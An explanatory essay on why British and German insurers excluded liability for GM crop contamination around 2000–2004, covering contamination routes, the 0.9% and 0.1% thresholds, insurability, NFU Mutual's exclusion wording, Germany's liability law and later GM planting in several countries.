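# Insurers' refusal to cover GM crop contamination, and what it suggests about AI exclusions

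## What crop contamination costs and when insurers will cover it

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose genes scientists have altered by genetic engineering, often so that it survives a weedkiller or resists an insect. Coexistence means growing GM, conventional and organic crops in one region while keeping the harvests separate enough to sell each as what it is. When the separation fails, GM material ends up in a crop sold as non-GM or organic. Critics of the technology call this contamination, while the industry prefers "admixture" or "adventitious presence". By early 2004, farm insurers in Britain and Germany had made clear that they would not cover a farmer's liability for it. Since 2024, liability insurers, chiefly in the United States, have been writing clauses that exclude artificial intelligence from their policies, which can be compared with the earlier refusal. The comparison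 depends on what kind of loss crop contamination is and what an insurer needs to know before covering any loss.

### How GM material reaches another farmer's crop

Pollen is the best-known route of contamination. Wind and insects carry it out of a GM field, and where it fertilises a conventional crop of the same species, some of the harvested seed is GM. How often this happens varies widely between plants. Ina Ebert and Christian Lahnstein of Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), set out their industry's options in a paper in Alarcón Fidalgo, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Lahnstein (2008), *New Challenges Facing Insurance and Reinsurance Markets*. They judged crossing almost inevitable in oilseed rape. More than 40 other kinds of plant were by then in GM trials or planned for them, and they doubted that any single insurance product could suit them all.

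A farmer can also sow GM material unknowingly if the merchant's seed was already impure. Under the British government's *GM Inspectorate seed audit programme*, a test should cover at least 3,000 seeds from a lot and be able to detect GM presence of 0.1%. If one seed in a thousand is GM, a sample of 3,000 will contain three GM seeds on average, but has about a 5% chance of containing none. If one in two thousand is GM, that chance is 22%. A properly conducted test can therefore miss GM seed in a lot, and every farm that buys from that lot may then receive some.

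Seed shed by a GM crop can lie in the soil and come up among a conventional crop in a later year. Drills, combines and trailers also carry grain from one field to the next unless somebody cleans them, and grain can mix again in stores and lorries. The Soil Association's *Farming organic standards GB*, the current rulebook of a British charity whose subsidiary certifies organic farms, includes all of these among the risks farmers must identify and reduce.

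Contamination usually lowers a crop's price and injures nobody. In the European Union (EU), regulators examine a GM crop's health and environmental effects before authorising farmers to grow it. The European Commission (2009) therefore treated coexistence as a matter of keeping crops apart and of the money lost when they mix. Britain's farming ministry, DEFRA, took the same approach in a 2006 consultation. Mondaq's *GM foods insurance angle to the DEFRA consultation paper* reports that the ministry defined the loss as the difference in a crop's value when the farmer has to sell it as GM instead of as non-GM or organic.

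That difference can vary widely. Ebert and Lahnstein pointed out that farmers can sell GM-labelled maize as cattle feed for nearly the same price. But a sweetcorn grower whose crop has crossed with a neighbour's GM forage maize may find that nobody buys GM sweetcorn, and so lose the full price of the crop.

### The 0.9% and 0.1% levels

Whether a farmer has lost anything depends on how much GM material the buyer will accept. EU law requires a GM label on food that contains more than 0.9% GM material. The Soil Association will not certify food as organic if it contains more than 0.1%, according to *Coexistence and Liability* (2004), the campaign group Greenpeace's summary of a report by the British government's biotechnology advisers. In its present standards, the association still tells businesses that test risky ingredients such as soya and maize to test down to 0.1%, "and not just to 0.9%".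 The standards describe 0.1% as the lowest amount that a laboratory can quantify, so this limit comes close to a ban on any GM material that a test can find.

EU organic law is looser than that. In 2007 ministers decided that food with up to 0.9% accidental or technically unavoidable GM content could keep its organic label, according to *EU Contamination Gives NZ Market Gain*, a New Zealand campaign group's press release on Scoop. Two British certifiers, the Soil Association and Organic Farmers and Growers, promised to keep their limit at 0.1%. Together they certified more than 90% of the country's organic food, according to *New GM rules could push up organic food prices*, a press report that the campaign site GMWatch reposted.

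The lower figure, 0.1%, may have mattered well beyond organic farming. The Soil Association told a parliamentary committee in 2004 that it had learned that all the supermarkets applied this figure in their own non-GM policies (GMWatch, *Evidence from the Soil Association to EFRA inquiry*). If so, most British farmers needed to meet it. The claim needs some caution because the association was arguing for 0.1% at the time and was reporting the supermarkets' practice at second hand.

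A crop with 0.5% accidental GM content needs no GM label, but its grower cannot sell it under the Soil Association's symbol. Even a positive test that turns out not to matter can cost the farmer money, because they have to stop selling the crop as organic until the doubt is cleared up.

### What a liability policy pays for

A first-party policy pays for the policyholder's own loss, as hail insurance does. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes others for harming them. Michael Faure, a legal scholar who wrote the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Study on Financial Security Mechanisms* (2021), stresses that the choice between them determines who pays for protection. Either the organic farmer buys cover against a neighbour's pollen, or the GM grower buys cover against the organic farmer's claim. Ebert and Lahnstein thought it would seem unfair to make the likely victim pay,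 at least while GM farmers remained the exception.

How often a liability insurer pays depends on the legal standard for liability. In a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, the person who caused the harm owes damages even if nobody was careless, so the insurer pays claims it could otherwise have defended.

Insurers write much of this cover by adjusting standard policy wordings. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from a policy. An endorsement is text attached to a standard policy that changes what it covers, and many exclusions are added this way. A policy that neither mentions nor excludes a risk may still cover it, which insurers call silent cover. Under affirmative cover, the policy names the risk and the insurer agrees to pay for it.

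Silent cover can be worth very little, and GM contamination is a good illustration. Ebert and Lahnstein went through the policies that might respond when a conventional farmer loses income, and found an obstacle in every one:

- The GM grower's liability policy looks like the natural place for the claim. But a lower price is usually a pure financial loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damaged property behind it, and such policies often covered that only up to a small sum or left it out. An insurer could also call drifting pollen gradual pollution, which these policies exclude in various ways. For a plant like oilseed rape it might argue that crossing was bound to happen and so was no accident.
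- The conventional farmer's crop insurance covers named natural hazards, and a neighbour's pollen is not usually among them.
- The conventional farmer's product liability policy comes into play if a customer finds the GM material after delivery and claims. It usually covers injury and damage to property only.
- The seed producer's product liability policy pays if the producer is liable, and as a rule the producer is not, because GM seed that grows as intended has no defect. A failure to warn the grower about crossing might be an exception.

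A seed company can still agree by contract to bear the farmer's loss, a promise called an indemnity. It protects the farmer only as far as its terms cover the loss and the company can pay.

### What makes a loss insurable

There is no agreed test for whether a risk is insurable. *The Insurability of New Liability Risks* (Lahnstein, 2004) starts from Walter Karten's remark that "insurability knows no basic formula". Still, the literature on GM crops repeatedly uses much the same conditions, and contamination meets some of them better than others.

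An insurer has to estimate how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. Multiplying the two gives the actuarially fair premium, which would just cover claims in the long run. Insurers normally base these estimates on past claims, but a new technology has hardly any. Faure calls the resulting doubt "insurer ambiguity", and it leads insurers to add a margin to the premium or decline the business. Crop contamination looks manageable in this respect, because crops have market prices and scientists can measure cross-pollination in field trials. Faure thought that losses from mixed crops should be predictable, and he found it striking that insurers usually excluded them together with damage to biodiversity, which is far harder to price.

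The harm also needs a definition that both sides can apply. Insurance Journal (2003) reported the reinsurer Swiss Re's view that insurers could cover damage to people and property, which money can compensate, but could not calculate the odds or size of damage to wildlife that nobody owns. A contaminated harvest has an owner and a price, but there was no agreed level of contamination at which the harm began. Ebert and Lahnstein wrote that the industry's main complaint was that nobody knew whether a GM farmer became liable only above 0.9%, or also at lower levels if the neighbour had promised customers a stricter limit. If the neighbour's crop contained 0.5% GM material, the GM farmer might owe nothing or the full loss, depending on a contract that the GM farmer's insurer had never seen.

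Part of the problem is that a legislature or court may change the liability rules after an insurer sets its price but before the claims arrive. A move to strict liability raises the number of claims that succeed. If victims no longer have to prove which farm the pollen came from, a grower may even have to pay for contamination caused by someone else's crop. Faure regarded proof of a causal link as an important condition for liability cover, and suggested that governments could make GM risks easier to insure by fixing the liability rules and setting clear standards of good practice.

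Policyholders should also be unable to cause the loss easily or hide their part in it. A grower with full cover has less reason to clean the combine or leave a barrier between fields, which economists call moral hazard. Growers whose land borders an organic farm will also be the keenest to buy, so an insurer that charges everyone the same price attracts the worst risks (adverse selection). Insurers usually respond by charging according to risk and attaching conditions. Ebert and Lahnstein proposed making cover depend on barriers, cleaned machinery and separate storage and transport. Such conditions are hard to check, because by the time a laboratory finds GM material in a grain store, it may be too late to tell whether anyone cleaned the combine at harvest.

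Finally, an insurer needs many policyholders whose losses do not happen at the same time. This condition is different in kind from the others, and is easiest to explain with numbers.

### An invented example

Suppose a farmer grows 80 tonnes of a non-GM crop and earns £40 a tonne more than the GM price. These figures, like all those that follow, are made up. Contamination costs the farmer 80 × £40 = £3,200. If the chance of contamination is 1% a year, the expected cost is £32 a year, and an insurer could charge £32 plus an amount for expenses and profit.

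Suppose the insurer knows only that the chance of contamination is between 0.1% and 10%. The expected cost then ranges from £3.20 to £320. A cautious insurer charges near the top of that range, and farmers who believe their own risk is low do not buy cover. This pricing problem is a real obstacle to a market, but the insurer can start with a high charge and lower it after watching the claims for a few seasons. Misjudging the risk of one farm costs the insurer at most £3,200.

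Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 farms against such losses, whether a GM grower or a seed merchant owes the money. Each farm has a 1% chance of a loss each year, and each accident has its own cause, such as a dirty combine or a badly placed field. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, totalling £32,000, which a charge of £32 per farm would exactly cover. Some years will be worse, but more than 20 claims would occur less than once in 500 years, so an insurer with £64,000 in hand is very safe.

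If the contamination instead comes from a single impure seed lot that all 1,000 farms sow in the same year, and the chance of that is still 1%, the expected cost remains £32 per farm and £32,000 in total. But in a typical century the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and £3.2 million in the other. That is a hundred times its yearly income from these policies and fifty times the reserve that seemed safe when the accidents were separate. If the bad year comes early, the insurer fails and the farms go unpaid.

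These losses are correlated, meaning that one cause produces many claims at once, so they do not average out across policyholders. Selling more policies normally steadies an insurer's results, but here it makes them less steady, since 2,000 farms sowing the same seed would mean a bill of £6.4 million. Even an insurer that knew the odds exactly would have to be able to find £3.2 million in any year. If investors want 8% a year for committing that sum, their return alone adds about £250 per farm to the £32. A change in buyers' standards could also cause many losses at once. If the large buyers all moved from 0.9% to 0.1%, every crop between those two levels would lose its extra price in one season, even with no more GM material in the fields than before.

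Insurers can manage this risk by buying reinsurance or splitting it among several companies, provided that others are willing to take a share. They can also cap what they pay out in a year. A cap of £64,000, the amount this insurer has available, would keep it solvent, but each farm would then receive £64 towards its £3,200.

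## How British and German insurers came to exclude GM crops, 1999 to 2004

One company, NFU Mutual, largely determined what British farmers could insure. In the trade-press feature *Growing pains*, Leonard put its share at around 70% of the country's farmers. The company is separate from the National Farmers' Union (NFU), the lobby group whose name it carries, and the two took different positions on GM crops.

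NFU Mutual's position became public in February 2000, after a Lincolnshire farmer, Peter Lundgren, tried to buy cover against GM contamination and learned that there was none. The insurer's spokesman, Tim Price, said that no insurer covered contamination by GM crops because the whole industry had adopted a standard clause excluding damage from gradual pollution (Davies, 2000, *GM growers could be sued*). Price advised farmers considering hosting GM trials to make sure that the company running the trial took on all liability.

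The clause fits reasonably well when pollen drifts over a hedge for several weeks, but less well when a dirty combine contaminates a load of grain in an afternoon. Price was also speaking for the whole market, including policies that NFU Mutual had not written.

### Endorsement 030A

By March 2001 NFU Mutual had written a specific exclusion. GMWatch's *NFU policy* (2001) reproduces the renewal notice farmers received, which a correspondent had sent to the campaign site. FARM's *No-one will insure GM crops* (2003), a press release from a new campaign group with working farmers on its board, gives the exclusion in almost the same words. Both copies come from opponents of GM crops, but both carry the insurer's reference number, 030A.

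In the notice, NFU Mutual said there was great uncertainty about the risks of growing GM crops. The government was then testing them on working farms, in trials known as the farm-scale evaluations. NFU Mutual thought the biotechnology companies should bear any liability from these trials, and told farmers to get that promise in a contract. It then added endorsement 030A to the part of the policy that covers public and product liability. The wording has four elements:

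- The endorsement excludes liability arising from the "production, supply of or presence on the premises of" a GM crop. The first two words apply to farmers who chose to grow or sell GM crops. "Presence" can also apply to farmers who never did. If a farmer unknowingly sowed impure seed and sold the harvest as non-GM, and the buyer then claimed, the insurer could refuse to pay.
- The liability has to be one that "may be attributed directly or indirectly to the genetic characteristics" of the crop. This narrows the exclusion. If a trailer of GM oilseed rape overturns and injures a cyclist, the policy still pays, because ordinary rape would have done the same harm. But "may" and "indirectly" leave the insurer a lot of room when the cause is in dispute.
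- NFU Mutual would not pay for "the spread or the threat of spread" of GM characteristics into the environment. The word "threat" extends this to cases where no GM material has crossed the boundary. FARM described one such loss: John Turner, a Lincolnshire dairy farmer, gave up a valuable crop of maize silks because of a GM trial next door, at a cost of about £2,500. If Turner had sued the neighbour, this endorsement would have ruled out a payment.
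- The endorsement also excludes liability for "any change to the environment" arising from research on GM organisms, or from testing or producing them. That takes in ecological damage as well as lost income.

NFU Mutual's endorsement left the rest of a GM grower's policy unchanged. In its notice, the insurer also offered growers free advice on security and on preventing malicious damage.

NFU Mutual told its policyholders that their existing policy already did not cover cross-pollination, whether by GM "or indeed any other crops", and that it was only making this clear. There is no sign that any British insurer had knowingly sold or priced contamination cover, so "withdrawal" is probably the wrong word. But NFU Mutual had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a clarification, and the new wording excluded much more than cross-pollination. Before the endorsement, a farmer facing a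 claim over impure seed or mixed grain could at least have argued that a policy that did not mention the subject covered it. The endorsement removed that argument, so farmers lost a possible claim on their insurer rather than cover it had promised.

### The contaminated seed of 2000

Impure seed was already a problem by then. In 2000 John Sanderson, a Suffolk farmer, found that 27 acres of newly sown oilseed rape contained GM seed, and ploughed in the crop. FARM said farmers had sown the contaminated seed on more than 30,000 acres (about 12,000 hectares) across the United Kingdom, and that all of it was eventually destroyed. The group blamed the government for not warning farmers in time. FARM gave no source for the acreage, and Sanderson sat on its board, so the figure may be unreliable.

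Even at a fraction of that size, this was a case of correlated losses. A liability policy would not have paid for the ploughed-in crop, because that was the farmer's own loss, but it might have paid if a farmer had sold the harvest and a buyer had claimed. The incident happened in the same year as Price's statement, and farmers had NFU Mutual's new wording, with its reference to mere "presence", by the following March. NFU Mutual did not mention the seed when it explained the change, though the timing suggests a possible link.

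### The FARM survey of October 2003

In October 2003 the British government was about to decide whether to allow commercial planting. FARM's staff and farmer members contacted what they called the five main underwriters and brokers for farm insurance. They asked each firm for its position on GM crops and whether approval would change it. FARM reported these answers:

| Firm | Position | Reason given |
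|---|---|---|
| AIUA (Norwich Union and Sun Alliance) | Excluded GM liability and expected no change | Long-term effects were unknown and might take generations to appear |
| Rural Insurance Group (Lloyd's) | Had a fixed exclusion, in the same bracket as terrorism | No track record on which to assess the risk, and too much public fear |
| BIB Underwriters (AXA) | Would refuse any policy associated with GM, including buildings | Cross-contamination, and arson or vandalism by protesters |
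| NFU Mutual | Would not insure farmers who chose GM, and sent them to the seed companies | The risks were not fully understood |
| Farm Web | Had no set position and would consider each case | It was reviewing the matter in light of reinsurers' positions and EU developments |

FARM's headline, "No-one will insure GM crops", overstated its findings. Four firms excluded GM liability or refused the business, but Farm Web had not decided. FARM also announced that non-GM farmers could not insure themselves against contamination. Price had said the same in 2000, but nearly all the answers FARM printed in 2003 are about farms that grow GM crops, so they are weak evidence of what insurance neighbouring farms could buy.

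The survey attracted attention mainly for its comparisons. An unnamed spokesperson feared that GM could turn out like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects before doctors understood the danger. Another recalled that insurers had covered asbestos fifty years earlier "without a care in the world" and now faced claims of hundreds of millions of pounds. FARM printed the asbestos remark twice, in slightly different words, so at least one version is not exact. The comparison with terrorism came from FARM's summary of Rural's answer. FARM's coordinator, Robin Maynard, took it as a judgement on how dangerous GM crops were, but it may only have meant that both were on Rural's list of standard exclusions.

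The trade news site Just Food provides some independent support. AXA confirmed that BIB had taken part in the survey, and backed its policy of turning down anything associated with GM crops. The Association of British Insurers accused FARM of "scaremongering", and its spokesman said that insurers would look at providing cover once the risks, if any, were known. The association was objecting to FARM's tone, and did not name any insurer that sold the cover.

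### Germany's liability law

In Germany the argument over insurance was tied to a new law, which the government of Social Democrats and Greens proposed in 2004 and Germany enacted that December. Section 36a of the law builds on the civil code's rules for neighbours. Those rules require landowners to tolerate some substantial nuisances that are normal for the area and that the neighbour cannot reasonably prevent, but landowners can claim compensation without proving that the neighbour was careless.

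Under Section 36a, GM material counts as a substantial nuisance if the affected farmer may no longer sell the crop, has to label it as GM, or loses the right to a label such as "organic". A GM grower can therefore owe compensation even after following every rule. Stafford reported in *GM law 'a blow for science'* that this was among the most disputed parts of the law.

The liability can also be joint. If several GM growers might have caused the contamination and nobody can establish which did, each is liable for the whole loss, unless a court can divide it according to what each contributed. Suppose three GM farms surround an organic field and the organic farmer loses €6,000. The farmer may demand the full €6,000 from any one of the three, but cannot recover more than that in total. An insurer that covers one of these farms may therefore have to pay for contamination caused by the other two,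 whose precautions it cannot inspect.

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 43. Sitzung* (2004), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing in June 2004, contains the main arguments on both sides. Felix Prinz zu Löwenstein, who chaired the organic food federation, said that any cut in the growers' liability would move the risk to someone else. He said that farmers who avoided GM should not have to bear that risk or find out which field the pollen came from. Horst Rehberger, economics minister of the state of Saxony-Anhalt, objected that people would be liable without proof that they had caused anything. He also thought the law breached the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, because organic farmers faced no such rule for the effects of their own pest control. Saxony-Anhalt later took the law to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld it in November 2010.

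A witness for the environmental group BUND said that many mills already rejected grain even when it contained less than 0.9% GM material, because they needed a safety margin. The witness proposed extending the law to compensate any farmer who could not honour a contract. Parliament did not add this to the list in section 36a, but the list begins with "in particular", so a court could still recognise such a case. It therefore remained unclear whether a grower could be liable for contamination below 0.9%, the question that troubled insurers most.

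### Insurers, farmers and KWS

The Deutscher Bauernverband, Germany's main farmers' union, gave its written evidence on 4 June 2004. Its *Antworten des DBV zum Fragenkatalog des Ausschusses für Verbraucherschutz, Ernährung und Landwirtschaft* (2004) called the risk to growers barely calculable and, as things stood, uninsurable. The union said it would have to advise farmers against growing GM crops if the bill passed unchanged. It was lobbying against strict liability, and uninsurability was one of its best arguments, but it offered no figures or insurers' statements to support the claim.

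The union agreed that farmers whose crops were contaminated needed a clear right to compensation, which the older law did not reliably give them. It wanted GM growers to pay only if they had broken the rules, and a fund to cover the remaining losses. Plant breeders would provide most of the money through a levy on the GM seed they sold. The union argued that the fund had to be compulsory because an attempt at a voluntary fund for damage from sewage sludge had failed.

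KWS, Germany's largest seed supplier, opposed the fund and rejected any liability for sound seed. KWS SAAT AG (2004) compared GM seed to a car. It argued that nobody expects the manufacturer to pay when a driver breaks the traffic rules and causes damage. In its view, farmers were free not to buy GM seed, and those who bought it had presumably decided that its advantages outweighed the possible liability. The company also thought a fund would encourage carelessness by spreading the cost over everyone.

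The car comparison is weaker than it looks, because section 36a made even careful growers pay compensation. KWS recognised this and proposed that neighbours should normally have to accept contamination without compensation if the grower had followed good practice. The company expected most such losses to be small, but farmers who had not chosen GM would still have borne them.

The insurers' refusal became news in early July. CropChoice's *German insurance industry refuses to cover biotech crops* (2004) reposted an agency summary of a *Tagesspiegel* newspaper report. According to this third-hand account, the German insurers' association refused to cover GM growers because it feared unpredictable damage from contamination. Asked about taking on the liability instead, a KWS spokesman said that crossing was unavoidable and "we will not run a risk".

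The association published its own position on 25 August 2004. *Risiken gentechnisch veränderter Organismen (GVO) heute und morgen* (Horster 2016), a newsletter of the reinsurer Gen Re, cites that position when discussing the exclusion of "normal operation" damage, which is harm that a product causes while working as intended. Nils Hellberg, the association's head of general liability, explained in an interview the following year the principle that whether damage occurs must depend on chance. Horster wrote that by 2016 standard German liability terms regularly excluded claims connected with GM crops.

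The Social Democratic party (SPD, 2008) reported that plans for a fund or an insurance scheme had quickly failed in later negotiations because seed companies, GM growers and insurers were all unwilling. The party itself had insisted that no public money go into either, because it feared open-ended costs.

### The reasons for refusing

The insurers gave several reasons, which apply to different kinds of harm. The most relevant to contamination is the shortage of past claims. Christian Jung, a plant scientist at Kiel, told the German hearing that farmers worldwide had grown GM crops on more than 300 million hectares over eight years without accidents or damage. His statement leaves out commercial losses, such as those from the American recall of food containing StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed. Foreign experience was also of limited use to insurers in Europe, because Europe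 had its own labelling rules and buyers' limits on GM content.

Useful measurements existed for some crops. KWS cited French trials in which 98% of maize pollen travelled no more than 10 metres, and contamination above 0.9% was unlikely beyond 50 metres. The company admitted that such data could not yet settle the rules for German farms, but an insurer could have used the data to price a small, capped policy for maize growers at the 0.9% level. The trials were less useful for a 0.1% limit, and of no use for oilseed rape.

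The comparisons with asbestos and thalidomide reflected a fear of delayed illness and ecological damage. Income lost to a contaminated harvest usually becomes apparent within a season or two, when somebody tests the grain. An insurer worried about delayed harm could have excluded health and environmental claims and still covered the fall in a contaminated crop's price. None of the four British firms that refused cover appears to have offered this.

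Strict liability cannot explain the British exclusions, because Britain had no law comparable to Germany's when insurers wrote them. Even under a milder law, German insurers would still have objected to covering damage from "normal operation", at least for crops such as oilseed rape.

BIB expected protesters to burn or vandalise GM farms, which would lead to claims on buildings and equipment even if no pollen left the field. Shoppers' hostility to GM crops could also make contamination more expensive by widening the price gap between GM and non-GM crops. Insurers could not estimate either effect from field trials.

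The NFU was more hopeful about insurance than NFU Mutual, the insurer that shares its name. In an extract from the union's coexistence policy published by GMWatch (2003), the NFU recommended that non-GM growers be compensated through insurance, which they would buy themselves and which might cost less if they took precautions. The union accepted that most insurers would be reluctant at first, but suggested that much of the uncertainty might disappear in the years after GM crops arrived. Maynard said it "beggars belief" to recommend a product that no company would sell.

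The NFU had not claimed that cover was available yet, so Maynard's reply missed part of the NFU's point. The harder problem was that British insurers wanted evidence from commercial growing before they offered cover, so the first growers would have to plant without it or find a seed company willing to indemnify them.

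## What happened to GM farming without insurance, 2004 to 2026

British farmers never had to decide whether to plant GM crops without insurance, because Bayer withdrew the one crop that was close to reaching them. Some German farmers planted GM crops even though insurers had refused to cover the liability. Spain had no special liability rules for GM crops, and Denmark set up a compensation scheme. Comparing the four countries gives a rough test of whether the lack of insurance held the crops back.

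### Chardon LL in Britain

Chardon LL was a GM maize, meant for cattle feed, that could survive a weedkiller. On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the government agreed in principle to farmers growing it commercially. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, she attached two conditions, both environmental. Farmers had to grow the maize as they had in the farm-scale trials, or in another way that did no harm, and Bayer had to study how weedkiller use on conventional maize was changing.

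Beckett separately promised to consult on how to compensate non-GM farmers who lost money through no fault of their own. The GM sector would have to fund any scheme. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported this as a condition of the approval, and it probably had that effect, since Beckett also expected coexistence rules to be in place before anyone planted.

Paul Rylott of Bayer told the Guardian that the industry would never agree to a compensation fund, because there was no evidence that genetic modification was harmful. His argument did not really address the proposal, which was about lost income, not safety. The campaign group GE Free NZ reprinted the article in its press release *GE companies will be held 'Liable'*, which also includes a milder response from the industry's trade body. The trade body ruled out a fund in advance but was willing to discuss "some suitable arrangement".

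Bayer gave up on Chardon LL on 31 March. Bayer CropScience (2004) said that details of the government's conditions were still missing, and that another "open-ended" delay would make the five-year-old variety "economically non-viable". The company did not mention insurance or the compensation fund. In eFeedLink's *Bayer Abandons UK GM Corn Plan* (2004), its spokesman Lutz Knabe said nobody had yet decided how far the maize must be from other crops, how much contamination was acceptable or who would be liable for damage. He also said that Chardon LL had lost its competitive edge because of the delays, and that British demand for feed maize was "very limited" anyway.

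Liability was therefore one of several reasons. The insurers' refusal may have contributed indirectly, since the government would have needed an industry fund less if growers could have bought cover. But insurance would not have settled the planting distances or made an ageing variety competitive. The government's study had found that the available GM crops offered British farmers only small benefits, and its public debate had found little support for growing them soon. John Whittingdale, speaking for the opposition, predicted that shoppers would refuse meat from animals fed GM crops.

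The EU had licensed no new GM crop since 1998, and five years after the Netherlands first approved Chardon LL seed, no farmer anywhere in the EU was growing it commercially. A clause in British farm insurance policies cannot explain why farmers in other EU countries weren't growing it.

The withdrawal left Britain with nothing to insure. No other GM crop was in the regulatory pipeline, as the Mail & Guardian reported, and the environment minister Elliot Morley said it was for the market to decide whether GM crops were viable (CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*). The government still worked on compensation. Its 2006 consultation offered three models:

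- GM farmers and seed companies would pay compensation themselves.
- The industry would run a voluntary scheme, with the seed companies responsible.
- The government would set up a compulsory scheme and the GM sector would fund it.

All of these defined "loss" narrowly. Mondaq reports that the scheme would not have paid for testing, losses further along the supply chain, or the removal of organic status from a field or a whole farm. An organic farmer would have had to go to court to recover the loss of organic status, which could easily be the largest loss. The ministry did not expect insurance to solve the problem in the short or medium term, or commercial planting to begin before 2009. Britain still had no commercial GM crop in 2013.

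### Germany's GM maize

Germany is a better test because its farmers had a GM crop to plant. The only one they could grow in these years was Monsanto's MON 810, a maize that produces its own insecticide. They planted 950 hectares in 2006, 2,685 in 2007 and 3,171 in 2008, according to Eurozine, and registered 3,596 for 2009. The government approved the varieties only at the end of 2005, so farmers could not have started much earlier whatever the insurers did.

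The new liability law did not stop planting altogether, so the farmers' union was wrong if it thought it would. But GM maize never reached 0.2% of Germany's maize area, and the farms that planted it were unusual. About 70 of the country's roughly 370,000 farms had registered for 2009, with an average of roughly 50 hectares of GM maize each. Most were large cooperatives in the east, where a farm can surround its GM maize with its own land and so has few neighbours who could claim against it under section 36a.

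Economic theory predicts something like this. Beckmann and Wesseler (2005), in *Spatial Dimension of Externalities and the Coase Theorem*, modelled a region where some farmers earn more from GM crops and others from conventional ones. Growing the two side by side adds costs, because contamination lowers the price non-GM farmers receive and preventing it requires barriers or distance between crops. Liability rules determine who bears these costs, but if neighbours can bargain freely, the same fields are planted with GM crops whichever side is liable.

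Suppose GM maize would earn a farmer an extra €3,000 a year but cost the neighbour €4,000 in lost sales. A farmer who is liable for that loss would not plant. A farmer who is not liable might still accept €3,500 from the neighbour not to plant, which would leave both better off. If bargaining is too difficult, the farmer would plant only when not liable. If the neighbour's loss were only €1,000, planting would be profitable under either rule.

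Farms with few neighbours are like the farmer who does only €1,000 of damage. But the model uses average losses and leaves out the fear of one very large bill, which is the reason to buy insurance, so it is hard to say how much of the German pattern came from the liability law and how much from the lack of insurance. Large farms may also have been quicker to try new seed for other reasons.

#### A guarantee to buy the neighbours' maize

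Monsanto and a feed company, Märka, found a partial substitute for insurance. In a January 2005 press release, *Privater Agrarhandel setzt Zeichen bei der Koexistenzsicherung*, Märka offered to buy grain maize from conventional farmers next to GM fields. It would pay the full market price for maize that needed no GM label, and sellers did not have to prove how much GM material their crop contained.

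The promise cost a feed company little, since a GM label hardly lowered the price of feed maize. It also avoided the arguments over proof that worried liability insurers, because a neighbour who had sold at full price had lost nothing and had no reason to trace the pollen to its source. But the offer was for conventional grain maize, so it would not have compensated an organic farmer for losing the higher organic price. Monsanto's German managing director, Ursula Lüttmer-Ouazane, also made clear that GM growers remained legally liable, so Märka's promise did not protect a grower whose neighbour turned down the offer and sued.

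Critics saw the arrangement as a sales tactic. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering, said Märka faxed all its customers to promote GM maize seed and then telephoned them. It also mentioned recurring reports that Märka gave some seed away or sold it very cheaply. If those reports are true, the German acreage partly reflects subsidy as well as farmers' own demand.

#### The 0.9% question and the 2009 ban

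The insurers' complaint that liability was unclear below 0.9% became weaker in these years. *Haftungsregelungen*, an ITAS briefing for a public dialogue on GM crops, reports that by 2008 the federal food safety office took the view that a grower owed nothing for contamination below that level, even if the neighbour had promised a customer a stricter limit. It also reports the organic associations' objection that their members could lose their organic price premium without compensation. There is no sign that insurers responded by offering cover. They may have wanted a court ruling first, or they may have thought about 70 farms too small a market.

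The government did more than the insurers to interrupt planting. In May 2007 the same office stopped Monsanto from selling MON 810 seed until it supplied a plan for monitoring environmental effects (ISAAA's *New Regulation Stops Marketing of GM Maize Seeds in Germany*, 2007). In April 2009, after fields for the new season had been registered, Germany suspended cultivation because of possible danger to insects. Several other EU countries had already banned the maize (the legal magazine *Forum Recht*, 2012). Until the suspension, the planted area in Germany had grown every year without insurance, although growth slowed from 183% in 2007 to 18% in 2008.

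### Spain and Denmark

Spanish farmers grew just under 20,000 hectares of GM maize in 1998 and more than 100,000 by 2013, about 30% of the country's maize. They did this without a compensation fund, special liability rules or dedicated insurance. Seed companies put in the seed bags guidance that recommended leaving 20 metres between GM maize and a neighbour's conventional maize.

The claim that this worked well comes largely from the British farm-supply industry, which was campaigning against stricter rules. It reported no lawsuits between Spanish neighbours and no "validated" cases of economic damage. The word "validated" excludes any complaint the industry did not accept. The industry also cited tests by Spain's agriculture ministry, which found an average GM content of 0.015% in 192 samples of maize for human consumption from Extremadura in 2004. In 2005 no sample of organic maize from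 Aragon exceeded 0.9%, but an organic buyer with a 0.1% limit could still have rejected some of it.

The lack of lawsuits does not prove that farmers had no losses either. Without strict liability, a farmer who found GM material in the harvest may have decided that suing was not worth it. But Spain's experience does show that GM farming can spread widely without insurance if the law leaves most of the risk with GM growers' neighbours.

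Denmark dealt with the risk directly. The state paid farmers for income lost through contamination, and paid organic farmers for restoring their fields as well. GM growers financed the scheme through a levy of about €13.40 a hectare, so 50 hectares of GM maize would have cost a grower about €670 a year. The industry called the levy a tax on innovation. Danish farmers did not take up GM crops commercially, even with a compensation scheme in place. Insect-resistant maize is only worth buying where the insect does real damage, and Danish growers also had to find buyers. (The Netherlands had a fund too, for cases where nobody was at fault, and organic farmers were among those who had to pay into it.)

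*Stand und Perspektiven der Grünen Gentechnik in Bayern* (Müller 2006) reports that GM crops covered 90 million hectares worldwide in 2005. By 2015 they covered 179.7 million, a figure Horster took from an industry-backed source. European insurers clearly did not stop the technology. But the growth is weak evidence that farmers can do without contamination cover, because many of them hardly faced that liability. Beckett told Parliament in 2004 that the United States had few coexistence measures, if any. Labelling there was voluntary, so a conventional farmer with some GM material in the harvest often had no loss to claim for.

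### Who paid for StarLink and LibertyLink rice

The largest contamination losses happened in the United States and came from crops that regulators had not fully approved. StarLink maize, which was not approved for food, turned up in taco shells, and the recall depressed the price of ordinary maize. StarLink's developer, Aventis CropScience, set aside €100 million in December 2000. The finance chief, Patrick Langlois, added that "we have significant insurance coverage" (Aventis (2000)). This is the clearest evidence that a developer, and perhaps its insurers, expected insurance to pay for GM contamination, although Aventis was still negotiating with the insurers and did not say how much they would contribute.

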